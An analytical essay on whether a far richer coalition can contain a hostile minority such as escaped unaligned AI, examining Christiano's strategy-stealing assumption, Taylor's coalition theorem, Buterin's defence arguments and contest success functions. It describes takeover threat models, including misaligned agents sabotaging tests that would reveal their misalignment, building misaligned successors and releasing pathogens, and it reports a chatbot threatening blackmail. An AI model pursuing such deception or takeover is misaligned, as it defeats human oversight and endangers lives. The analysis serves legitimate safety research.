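# Whether a much richer coalition can contain a hostile minority by outspending it

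## The claim that a much larger side can contain a smaller hostile one

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a large group can outspend a small hostile one and so keep it from doing catastrophic harm. In their examples the small group is usually made up of AI systems that have slipped out of human control, but the argument would also fit a terrorist cell or a small state. In a well-known version, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano supposes that unaligned AI, meaning roughly AI that pursues ends its makers never wanted, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Resources here means anything that helps a group get its way, such as computers, land, minerals, money and labour.

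Christiano hopes that the humans would end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. If they are divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and every group can find a plan for gaining influence that works as well as the AI's, then each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. The assumption that every group can find such a plan is called the strategy-stealing assumption, and it relies on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*.

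He closes the case by remarking that a majority need not copy the minority at all. In practice it could do better than 99%, because its members could get together and stop the unaligned systems. This is the claim at issue here, and it differs from the one about the 99 groups. To match the AI's gains, a group only has to do well for itself, but stopping the AI depends on how well the humans' resources work against the AI's, which the division into groups doesn't show.

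The AI in this scenario is a hostile minority, meaning an actor that has a small share of total resources and is willing to harm the rest. The humans, together with any AI they control, are the majority coalition. Containment means keeping the minority from causing catastrophic harm or seizing control, with or without destroying it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak goes as far as to claim that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), though he warns readers that he has left out hedges and caveats.

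### Aligned and unaligned AI in the same world

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. So an assistant that buys apples for an owner who turns out not to want them has made a mistake but is still aligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Such a system might give false information, conceal what it has done or resist being shut down.

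Such a system can appear without anyone wanting it. Developers shape an AI's behaviour largely by training, which includes giving it feedback, and a system can learn to earn good feedback without doing what the feedback was meant to encourage. Early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that more capable systems exploit this process more. One of its examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack him. The report leaves open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes more recent cases in which misaligned AI agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

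It is less clear why aligned and unaligned AI would coexist with the aligned kind far ahead. If developers fail at alignment and deploy their systems anyway, the unaligned AI would probably come to hold most of the resources, and the 99-to-1 case would not arise. It is most likely to arise if developers have mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems still get built, by accident or by someone malicious. In the comments under his post, Christiano adds that it could also arise because people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI when that seems like a good idea, and many others may not be trying to solve alignment at all.

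A mixed world can also arise by chance alone. *The polarity problem draft* compares a future with a single superintelligence to a future with many. If each superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, a single one will probably be unaligned, leaving humanity with no advocate, whereas about a tenth of many will be on humanity's side. Humanity may then survive if the aligned ones form a critical mass. But here the aligned AIs are the minority, the reverse of Christiano's case.

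There is a serious argument that mixed worlds will be rare because nearly all advanced AI will be aligned or nearly all of it will be unaligned. Training a leading AI costs far more than running it, so most organisations will buy or copy an existing system instead of training their own. Rivals who do train their own will stay close to the methods that worked. And if developers use one generation of AI to help build the next, its faults are likely to carry over. The usual reply is that companies adapt the same base system to different tasks with different data, and that alignment may depend a good deal on this last stage. The question is open, but if the argument for uniformity is right, the majority in the 99-to-1 case already has most of what it needs before any contest begins.

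### From having more to being safe

Christiano's remark goes straight from the majority's wealth to its safety. Spelled out, the reasoning has some steps in between:

1. The majority has far more resources than the minority.
2. It converts enough of them into defence, into monitoring (finding the minority and watching what it builds) and into counter-technology, such as a vaccine against a particular pathogen or a patch for a particular software flaw.
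3. These outmatch whatever the minority can build with its own share.
4. So the minority cannot do catastrophic harm.

The conclusion does not follow if "outmatch" means that the majority stops most attacks, since one that gets through might be enough to cause a catastrophe. It does follow if the word means that the majority stops every catastrophic attack, but then someone has to show that money can buy that level of protection.

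Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) is the fullest recent attempt to fill in the intermediate steps of this argument. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which the world's leading AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. He objects that the attacker gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

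Buterin gives rough numbers for disease. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. An outbreak dies out when R0, the average number of people whom one case infects in a population without immunity, falls below one. Buterin puts the combined reduction in R0 at perhaps 10 to 20 times and thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18, so a tenfold reduction would not quite stop it, and a designed pathogen could be worse than measles. Still, Buterin says that these figures are far from the best achievable.

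He makes a similar argument about software. If only an attacker has a superhumanly good bug-finder, the attacker will break into many systems, but once everybody has one, developers find the bugs before they release the code.

Buterin's attacker is the most powerful AI in the world, a much harder opponent than one with 1% of the resources, so if his argument holds, it should also hold in Christiano's case. But his argument requires that the leading AI not already control the authorities that run physical security around the world, not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not control what people read and hear so tightly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He thinks all of these conditions are achievable, but he calls the whole argument speculative.

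### Keeping a share, winning a war, preventing a catastrophe

"The majority comes out fine" can describe several quite different results.

The claim may mean that the majority keeps its proportional share of the future. If the majority starts with 99 times as much as the minority and both sides double their factories and computers every two years, then after twenty years each has about a thousand times what it started with, and the split is still 99 to 1. The claim may also mean that the majority wins a prolonged conflict. For example, each side might wreck the other's power stations, but only the majority can rebuild its own within a month, and after three years the minority has nothing left to fight with. Or it may mean that no catastrophe happens, for example because inspectors find the minority's laboratory and close it before anything leaves the building.

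Now suppose the inspectors come a week late. A pathogen gets out and kills about 800 million people, one in ten, before a vaccine arrives. Automated factories keep running. Over the next two years, the majority finds and switches off all of the minority's machines. It has won the war and raised its share of the world's resources from 99% to 100%, but it has also suffered the deadliest disaster in recorded history.

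The majority can also avoid a catastrophe but still lose a good part of its share. An unaligned AI might never attack anyone and just invest better than humans do, until its share has grown from 1% to 30%.

Christiano's example of the 99 groups concerns only the share of what he calls flexible influence, which is influence, like money or computing power, whose holder can decide later how to use it. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his, objected in the comments that people, including himself and Christiano, conflate this claim about share with the stronger claim that holding so much influence leads to an acceptable outcome. In the pathogen example, the claim about share leaves out the loss of 800 million lives.

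The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction in its definition of "loss of control", which covers cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of such incidents on that distinction. A war that the majority wins with terrible losses belongs under "extremely costly", so it counts as a loss of control by this definition even though the majority wins.

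Buterin grants that an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever humans do. He hopes for deterrence instead. If any attack has a high chance of at least partly failing, an AI that already enjoys a powerful position may decide not to risk it. That would prevent the catastrophe even if defenses were imperfect. But deterrence works best on an AI with a position to lose. Christiano's majority intends to shut the minority down, and an AI that expects to be shut down anyway has much less reason to hold back.

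### What "more" can mean

The chain begins with the majority having more, and people measure this in ways that can give opposite answers.

Whether a hostile minority can afford an attack depends on how much money it has, not on how much richer the majority is. The world produces over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so at a ratio of 99 to 1 the minority's share is more than a trillion dollars, about what the United States spends on its armed forces. If an attack costs ten million dollars, the minority can afford it whether the majority is 99 or 9,999 times richer. As the world economy grows, the minority can afford more kinds of weapons even if the ratio stays the same. The majority's extra wealth helps only to the extent that it can be spent on something that makes the attack fail.

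The 99-to-1 ratio can also change over time. If the minority's resources grow at a continuous rate *g* and the majority's at a lower rate *h*, the two sides will have equal resources after ln 99 / (*g* − *h*) years. A minority that doubles every year would catch up with a majority that doubles every two years in a little over 13 years. AI systems might well grow like this, since anyone with enough computers can run more copies of a program. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and hold more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated.

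A side may also own far more than its committed share, the part of its wealth that it puts into the contest. A minority that owns 1% of the world's resources and devotes 80% of that to an attack spends 0.8% of the total. If the majority devotes half a percent of its 99% to stopping the attack, it spends just under 0.5%, less than the minority. The majority could easily match everything the minority has by committing a little over 1% of its wealth, but it might not do so in time. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader disagrees with Buterin, arguing that societies seldom build defences before a disaster and often don't build them after one. The reader points out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, laboratory work that can make pathogens more dangerous.

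Finally, a side can be ahead in physical resources and behind in technology. Buterin's argument depends on the defenders' AI being only somewhat weaker than the attacker's, and he says that defence becomes unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. A count of factories or money may not reveal such a lead. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how it could build up inside an AI company that leaves its research to AI agents. Misaligned agents would build misaligned successors, each more capable than the last, and sabotage the tests that would have revealed the misalignment. They would run on the company's own computers, which a comparison of the two sides would have counted among the 99%'s resources.

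## What the symmetry argument for majorities proves

The theorem behind Christiano's 99 groups is about a simple game that Jessica Taylor set up to find out how much of the future a coalition can count on when it knows little about the world it will be competing in. Her proof is short and sound, but it is hard to say how much of the result applies to a contest with someone who wants to do harm.

### A game with a fixed total

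In Taylor's game, *n* players each choose an action and then receive a share of a prize. A player's share can depend on everyone's actions and on a fact about the world, *X*, that the players may not know. No share can be negative, and the shares always add up to one, which is why Taylor calls it a unit-sum game.

Her theorem also requires the game to be symmetric, meaning that shares depend on what the players do, not on who they are. If Ann digs a mine and gets 3% while Ben plants a forest and gets 1%, then swapping projects would have given Ben 3% and Ann 1%.

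A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is its plan for choosing those actions, and the plan can involve chance, for example "70% of the time we all mine, and otherwise we all farm".

Taylor's Theorem 2 says the following. Suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1. Then, whatever policies the other players have, the coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, for every possible *X*. The expected share is the average over all the ways the dice could fall. The proof goes like this:

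1. Treat everyone outside the majority as a single opposing coalition with *m* players. This is the strongest opponent that they could form, and it has at most 1/*k* of all the players.
2. Divide the majority into *k* − 1 groups of *m* players each. If some players are left over, they can do anything.
3. Let each group choose its actions by the minority's own policy, rolling its own dice.
4. There are now *k* groups that behave alike, counting the minority. By symmetry they all have the same expected share. Together they can't expect more than the whole prize, so the minority expects at most 1/*k* of it.
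5. The rest goes to the majority.

Take *k* = 100, with one hostile player and 99 others. Suppose the hostile player puts its money into solar farms with probability 70% and into mines with probability 30%, and each of the other 99 independently chooses with the same probabilities. All 100 players are in the same position, so each expects 1/100 of the prize and the majority expects 99/100. This holds whichever investment turns out to be better, because every player has the same chance of having picked it.

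Sometimes a majority can do much better than this. Taylor's other theorem uses a game in which everyone names a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. If a majority secretly draws a number at random and all its members name it, that number wins. An outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming it too, so the majority expects at least 99.9% of the prize, even if it has only 51% of the players. Because a minority can be left expecting almost nothing, Taylor doesn't look for a general guarantee for minorities.

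But this trick needs a secret that more than half of all the players share. Taylor points out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round, and if the number leaks, the outsiders name it too and collect their proportional share. The 99 groups need no shared secret, because each makes its own random choices without even having to talk to the others.

### How two players can beat three

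Because *k* has to be a whole number, Taylor's guarantee goes up in steps. A coalition with 70% of the players can count on two thirds of the prize, but one with 60% can count on only half. Stuart Armstrong showed that in some games no policy can get the 60% coalition its full 60%.

The simplest version of his game, which a reader suggested to him, has five players who each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays a dollar, and the others split the money equally. Suppose two players team up against the other three, and one always picks red while the other always picks blue.

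If the three all pick blue, there are four blues and one red. Each blue pays $1 and the red collects all $4, so the pair gains $3 overall and the trio loses $3. The trio loses less if it splits, say into two blues and one red. Then three blues pay $1 each and two reds collect $1.50 each. The pair gains $1.50 and loses $1, while the trio gains $1.50 and loses $2. Picking two reds and one blue gives the same result. So the trio always loses at least 50 cents, even if it sees the pair's choices before making its own.

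Adding one dollar to every player's result and dividing by five turns this into one of Taylor's games, because no result is then negative and the results sum to one. With its best play, the trio gets (3 − 0.5)/5, which is exactly half, and the pair gets the other half. The theorem guarantees a 60% coalition at least half, and the trio can get no more than that, so the theorem's bound cannot be improved. With more players and colours, the gap between a coalition's share of the players and its share of the prize can grow. In a game with 299 players and 100 colours, a team of 100 can take half of the prize from the other 199.

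The three players can't just copy the two, because one of them would be left over, and everyone else's gains come from that player's losses. In the same game with seven players, a team of four can split evenly and beat a team of three. Leftovers matter much less when the minority is tiny. A majority of slightly under 99% can still count on 98/99 of the prize, or about 98.99%.

So Armstrong's game only slightly weakens the 99-to-1 case as an argument about shares. It is a bigger problem for the idea that a majority can always use its size to do better than its share, because a game can treat every player alike and still give a majority no way to turn its extra members into an advantage.

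### The assumptions in a fight

Taylor's assumptions are each reasonable when the players compete for land or customers, but they fit much less well when one player wants to hurt the others.

The total in Taylor's game is fixed, so nobody can destroy anything. Suppose an attack ruins half of the world's farms and factories. If the shares are shares of what remains, they still add up to one and the theorem can still hold, but the majority's 99% is 99% of half as much. If they are shares of what the world had before the attack, they no longer add up to one and the theorem doesn't apply.

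Rivals who don't attack each other can shrink the total too. Suppose that two equally rich groups each own half of a territory worth 1, and that they race for a second territory, also worth 1, which they will divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. If one group spends *a* and the other spends *b*, the first ends up with (½ − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*). At the margin, each extra unit it spends costs it 1 and wins it *b*/(*a* + *b*)². When both groups spend the same amount, the cost and gain balance at *a* = *b* = ¼. Each group finishes with ¾, so their shares are still equal, but together they have 1.5 out of a possible 2 because they spent a quarter of the total on the race.

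Christiano defends something like a fixed total. He is interested in the very long run, when most resources will come from distant stars, and nothing we do now changes how many stars there are. Decisions today might change the date at which people reach them by decades, which is very little compared with the billions of years over which astronomical events unfold. He makes an exception for extinction. This seems fair for the very long run, but by that measure a plague that killed 800 million people would leave the total almost unchanged. A theorem that assumes a fixed total therefore leaves out most of the disasters that containment should prevent.

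The majority also has little reason to copy an attacker, because if the minority's policy is to release a pathogen, 99 groups that follow the same policy will release 99 more.

In Taylor's game, an action that works for one player works equally well for any other. An AI that runs on computers can't catch a disease, so releasing a disease has a different result for the AI than for a group of people. Christiano notes that AIs may have weaknesses of their own because they depend on complicated infrastructure. Those weaknesses may help the majority, but they don't make the game symmetric.

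Taylor herself raises a subtler difficulty, which is that what a player should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has. If the minority gets rich by mining the lithium under its own land, a group with no lithium gains nothing by copying it. So she suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan, something like "find the scarcest thing you own and sell it". She adds that it isn't obvious how to infer the general method from what another player does.

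Counting resources as players has a similar problem, because it treats each one percent of the world's wealth as one of 100 identical players. If the minority's one percent includes the only factory for some essential part, none of the other 99 players can do what the minority does.

Under the theorem, the majority has a good reply to any policy the minority adopts. In the proof, that reply is to use the same policy, so the majority has to know what it is. John von Neumann's minimax theorem offers a way round this in principle. It covers games between two sides with a fixed total and a finite number of moves. In such games, a side that has a good enough reply to every plan the other might use also has a single policy that does at least as well against all of them. A majority that knew exactly how actions turn into shares could then work out a safe policy without any spies. That calculation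 may be too hard in practice, since nobody has been able to work out perfect play in chess, where the players also know all the rules.

The majority does even worse if the minority knows a fact that the majority doesn't. Suppose 100 players compete for a prize that goes to whoever names a secret number between one and a million, and everybody splits the prize if nobody gets it right. Only the hostile player knows the number. The game has a fixed total and treats all the players alike, but the hostile player still takes nearly everything because the other 99 will almost never guess correctly. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, since a policy in her game can't depend on the unknown fact *X*. A real example might be a flaw in widely used software that only the minority has discovered.

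A group can know what its rival is doing and still be unable to do it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's assumption, gives the example of a hedge fund whose competitor makes money by training a machine learning model on old market data. Without capable engineers, the fund can't imitate this, but it may not need them if it gets the competitor's code and data. Conversely, a very skilled fund may need to know nothing about its competitor, because "do whatever makes the most money" is enough of a plan.

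The essay considers an AI that would gain power if all humans were dead. Humans obviously can't use the same plan to gain power for themselves, so the essay proposes that they copy the thinking behind it, learning to reason as the AI does when it looks for clever ways to kill them. This would give defenders time to prepare for attacks they think of in advance. But it does not restore the symmetry, because the theorem requires the majority to get as much out of this reasoning as the minority does, and someone who knows how to design a pathogen doesn't necessarily know how to stop it.

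### Christiano's looser version

Christiano assumes only that each group of humans has an "analogous" strategy that captures a "similar" amount of flexible influence. He doesn't claim that the world meets Taylor's conditions. The words "analogous" and "similar" make his assumption much looser than the theorem, and harder to prove or refute.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an old argument about board games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a plan that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that plan as if going second. An extra mark on the board never hurts in this game, so the first player would always win too. They can't both win, so no such plan exists. The first player takes the second player's plan without having to watch an opponent and copy the moves. Christiano uses the phrase in the same spirit, explaining in the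 comments under his post that it means using a strategy the other player could have used.

He bases the assumption on his view that the long-term future depends on which outcomes are possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. He believes that we can hardly change what is possible, except by causing extinction, so most of what we do matters by shifting influence from some preferences to others. Influence comes largely from resources, and ways of gaining resources seem easy to copy. For example, an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and have the profits paid into a different bank account.

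Some plans work by helping allies, as when a minority trades mainly with others who share its values. Christiano says a majority can copy this because its own values are at least as common, whereas a minority can't copy a majority that does it. He is less sure about plans that depend on the details of an institution. In a parliament with obscure rules, some manoeuvre may favour one set of values in a way the other side can't imitate. The majority would then have to be able to replace the parliament, and he isn't certain that even this would work.

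Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption. After listing eleven ways it could fail, he concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people also think about how it might fail. The failures that bear on containment are AI that humans can't align, the physical fragility of humans, their openness to manipulation, threats to destroy the world, recklessness, the minority's greater unity, and its willingness to spend more of what it has on the future. He considers the first the most important.

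Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the post, connects several of the failures to Taylor's fixed total and adds another. When a large group pays to make extinction less likely, a small group gets the same protection for free. The small group can spend the money it saves on growing, so it may end up with more than its share without attacking anyone.

Some readers found the list of exceptions more convincing than the verdict and decided that the assumption is mostly false. How much the exceptions matter depends on what the assumption is used for. Christiano says he wrote the post because he needed the assumption as a step in another argument, such as the claim that a certain kind of AI would lead to a decent outcome if strategy-stealing works. For that purpose it only has to be a useful starting point, and researchers can use the exceptions to see what they still have to fix. Wei Dai suggested that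 this makes it more of a goal than an assumption. He added that if the goal is too hard to reach, it would make more sense to try to prevent unaligned AI from arising, by getting far enough ahead or by coordinating governments. Someone who wants to know whether 99% of the world's resources will keep people safe can't leave the exceptions to be fixed later, because a hostile minority will look for them.

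### Whether humans can match a better strategist

Dai's main objection, made in the comments on Christiano's post, concerns humans who rely on their own judgement. He imagines an unaligned AI with a long-term strategy that these humans can't observe or can't understand. Their own AI might be just as intelligent, but if it serves what its users want at the moment, it would pass over a brilliant plan because nobody had asked for it or could see the point of it.

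Christiano replied that he pictures the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, rather than literally observing its rival. Dai asked how that could work when the unaligned AI plans towards a definite final goal and the aligned one has no such goal. Christiano answered that the aligned AI tries to find a strategy that is good for its user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it could look for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals.

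Dai then asked what happens if the user doesn't realise that some resource is valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes a long time to develop. Christiano thought that a user who expects other agents to be gathering more useful things would want an AI that gathers the same things, and that the AI would know this.

Dai was not satisfied and gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the opponent keeps getting better positions, but this doesn't tell them which move to make. All they can do is hand over every decision to an AI of their own that plays to win. The exchange ended there without agreement.

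Christiano's position is consistent, but it depends heavily on how well alignment turns out. He expects the AI that people use to learn from an even smarter AI, one that has all the information unaligned systems have about which resources are worth having. If researchers can build this, each of the 99 groups can plan as well as the minority. But if they can build only an AI that takes actions its users can understand and approve, each group plans a little worse than the minority, and the symmetry no longer holds.

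Dai's objection may be weaker for containment than for the long-run future. It is very hard to say what people will want in a thousand years, and handing that question to an AI is risky. "Make sure nobody releases an engineered disease" is a much clearer instruction, closer in clarity to "win this game of chess". A majority could give an AI that job without settling what it wants from the future. But the majority would still have to let the AI take actions that no person understands, in laboratories and computer networks where a mistake could kill people, so the handover would be much more dangerous than in chess.

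### A strike that ends the game

A commenter on Christiano's post raised a more direct problem, which is that the majority may not be able to copy a strategy in time. If two gunfighters are equally fast and one decides to shoot first, the other sees too late that this is an excellent strategy. In Go and similar games, weaker players who copy their opponent's moves tend to lose because they are always one move behind. If the minority can wipe out everyone else in one blow, nobody will be left to copy it. The commenter believes that with today's technology a group with a quarter of a percent of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning this way, but gives no calculation to support the figure.

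The reply is that strategy-stealing means only that if one side has a good strategy available, the other side has one too. It doesn't mean that copying your opponent is a good strategy, which is false in a gunfight. Either gunfighter could have shot first, and the majority could likewise strike before the minority does. With 99 times the resources, it could strike very hard. The commenter who raised the problem answered that the majority would first have to know it had an enemy, and a minority planning such an attack would try to stay hidden. This is a strong answer, because even a much richer side can't strike first against an enemy it doesn't know about.

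Even without secrecy, the theorem can hold in full and still allow a catastrophe. Suppose 100 equally rich groups, one of them hostile, are all trying to build a weapon that can disable anyone it is aimed at, and the first to finish takes everything. Nobody is hiding, all the groups are equally good at the work, and each has a 1% chance of finishing first. The majority of 99 groups has a 99% chance of taking everything, so its expected share is 99%, as Taylor's theorem guarantees. But the hostile group still has a 1% chance of finishing first and killing everyone else. In a world of about eight billion people, that is about 80 million expected deaths.

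Even if every assumption holds, the symmetry argument supports only a proportional expected share, not containment. To contain a minority, the majority has to push the chance of a successful attack well below the minority's share of the resources, and symmetry alone gives no reason to think it can. Taylor's number-naming game and Armstrong's red-and-blue game both have a fixed total and treat all players alike, yet a majority that acts together gets nearly everything in Taylor's game, while three players out of five can't get more than half in Armstrong's. When Christiano says that a majority can stop a minority, he is assuming that the real contest is more like Taylor's game. Whether he is right depends on how much a defender's spending lowers an attacker's chance of success.

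## How an advantage in resources changes the odds of a successful attack

Economists who study conflict describe the effect of spending with a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives an attack's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success can be the chance that the attack works or an amount, such as the land an army captures. *F* should rise with *A* and fall with *D*. Many formulas meet these conditions, but they give very different odds to a side with 99 times the resources.

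### Ratios and differences

Most economists use the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study how firms compete for government favours:

*F*(*A*, *D*) = *A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *D*ᵐ)

The number *m* sets how decisive a lead in spending is. If the attacker invests 1 and the defender invests 99, the attack succeeds about 9% of the time when *m* is ½, 1% of the time when *m* is 1, and about once in 9,800 tries when *m* is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey *Economics of Conflict* (2006) explains *m* in terms of luck. Suppose each side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. The less those factors vary, the higher *m* is. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the stronger side always wins, as it does in Lanchester's equations of combat.

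The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two investments:

*F*(*A*, *D*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*D* − *A*)))

Here e is about 2.718, and *k* sets how much each extra unit of spending counts. If *k* is 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plots, an attacker who spends 1 unit succeeds about 2% of the time against a defender who spends 99. If both sides double their spending, the attacker's chance falls to 0.04%, because the gap has grown from 98 to 196. In the ratio form, doubling both sides' spending leaves the attacker's chance unchanged. So if the world economy grows and everyone keeps the same share, the majority becomes much safer under the formula based on the gap, but not under the ratio form.

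Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effect. He thought the difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. He also wanted a formula in which an extra battalion matters most when the two armies are almost equal. He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which found roughly this pattern.

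Under the difference form with *k* at 0.04, an attacker who invests nothing still succeeds 1.9% of the time. This is reasonable if success means the share of its wealth that a defeated country keeps, since a conqueror can't find and carry off everything. It makes no sense as the chance of releasing a pathogen, because an attacker who invests nothing has no pathogen to release. The ratio form is therefore the more natural choice for catastrophic attacks, but there is little evidence about which value of *m* to use. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any of these formulas.

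Whether a weaker side will give up also depends on the formula. In the ratio form it never does, because if one side spent nothing, the other could take everything with a tiny investment, and the first could then win most of it back by investing slightly more. In the difference form, one side may prefer to submit. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing and accepts a 6.7% chance of winning. The side that submits here values the prize less, so a majority can't assume that a fanatical minority will submit just because it is poor.

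### Why the poorer side fights harder

These odds take each side's investment as given, but both sides also have other uses for their money. Hirshleifer (1991) pointed out in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because it is in their interest to put a larger share of their resources into the fight.

In a model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two sides each divide their resources between guns and butter, and the winner of a ratio-form contest takes all the butter. If *m* is 1 and both sides are equally good at making butter, each spends half of the two sides' average wealth on guns. So a side with 120 and a side with 80 both spend 50. They make 70 and 30 units of butter, and each has an even chance of winning all 100, despite their unequal wealth.

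When one side is more than three times as rich as the other, the poorer side runs out of resources before it can match the richer side's guns. If the richer side has 99 units and the poorer side has 1, the poorer side spends its whole unit on guns and the richer side spends only 9, which gives the poorer side a 10% chance of winning. The richer side could reduce this to 1% only by spending everything on guns, which would leave it no butter to protect. It stops at 9 because a tenth unit of guns would use up more butter than it would save.

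A higher *m* helps the richer side. In the same model, the poorer side's chance of winning is about 1.4% when *m* is 3 and below 1% when *m* is 4. This fits Hirshleifer's qualification that the richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough. But decisiveness isn't always sufficient. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, study contests that the higher bidder always wins, but where the bids can change the prize's value, as fighting might. They find that a player with higher costs and less to gain can still get the larger payoff.

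The side that is worse at peaceful work also has an advantage in the guns-and-butter model, so long as the two sides aren't too unequal, because it gives up less butter for each gun. If *m* is 1 and one side is four times as productive as the other, the less productive side makes twice as many guns and wins two times out of three.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox in laboratory experiments and found support for it. But the model describes two sides competing for the same goods. A minority that wants to kill people has other reasons to spend everything, and a majority that expects to die if it loses should spend far more than 9 of its 99 units. Even so, a 99 to 1 advantage in wealth can shrink to a 9 to 1 advantage in spending on the contest without anyone on the richer side making a mistake.

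### One attacker and a hundred targets

If the majority commits all 99 of its units and *m* is 1, the attacker has a 1% chance of success. Two changes can make this much worse for the majority.

The attacker's resources may be more effective than the defender's. For example, making a pathogen might be far cheaper than protecting people from it. If each unit of attack counts ten times as much as a unit of defence, the attacker's chance is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%.

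The defender may also have to protect many places at once. If it divides its 99 units evenly over 100 targets, each gets 0.99. The attacker sends its whole unit to one target, so it succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 0.99), or about half. With a thousand targets, its chance is 91%. When *m* is 1, multiplying the number of targets by ten has the same effect as making the attacker ten times as effective, so an attacker with a tenfold edge and a hundred targets to choose from also succeeds about 91% of the time.

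A higher *m* doesn't protect the majority when there are 100 targets. The two sides' investments are almost equal at the target the attacker chooses, and equal investments give even odds whatever *m* is.

The odds therefore depend heavily on how many targets the attacker needs to hit. If it must disable all 100 to cause a catastrophe, it has to divide its forces too. It then has 0.01 units against the defender's 0.99 at each target, which gives it a 1% chance at each one and practically no chance of disabling all 100. A country with 100 power stations is much safer if it can get by with 60 than if a failure at one spreads to the rest.

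### Many small attempts

An attacker can also divide its own budget and try repeatedly. Whether this helps depends on *m*. Suppose the defence meets each attempt at full strength, as a good filter would, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. With 1 unit against 99, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is:

| *m* | One attempt with the whole budget | 100 attempts with a hundredth each |
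|---|---|---|
| ½ | 9% | 63% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

When *m* is 1, an attempt that uses a hundredth of the resources has almost exactly a hundredth of the chance of success, so a hundred of them give the attacker about the same chance as one full-sized attempt. When *m* is below 1, the first bit of effort counts most, so small attempts achieve more for their size than large ones. Phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away their passwords, may work like this, since an email takes little effort to send and has a reasonable chance of fooling somebody. When *m* is above 1, small attempts achieve less for their size. For example, an attacker with a tenth of the uranium needed for a bomb can't set off even a small nuclear explosion.

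The result changes if each attempt uses up part of the defence, as it does when the defender has to fire something at each one. Each attempt then meets only a hundredth of the defender's resources, so the ratio stays at 99 to 1. If *m* is 1, each attempt has a 1% chance and the attacker succeeds at least once 63% of the time. Even if *m* is 2, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.01% to about 1%. Dividing the budget in this case helps the attacker at every value of *m*.

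### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investments together. AI might well lead to this, since it could make many kinds of work cheaper for both. They find that in some kinds of conflict, such growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The first model describes an invasion. A defender has to hold a front with *N* points and doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates on as many points as it can fill to the maximum useful density, beyond which soldiers and vehicles get in each other's way. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs a local advantage of more than *B* to 1 to break through. The force that gets through at each point is the attacking force minus *B* times the defending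 force, or zero if that is negative.

An attack can go from succeeding to failing as both armies grow, even if they stay equal in size. Suppose a front has ten points, *B* is 2, and at most one unit fits at each point. With one unit each, the attacker puts everything at one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit because the defender is spread evenly, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, the attacker fills two points and 1.2 units get through. With three units each, 1.2 units again get through, and with four, 0.8 do. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through.

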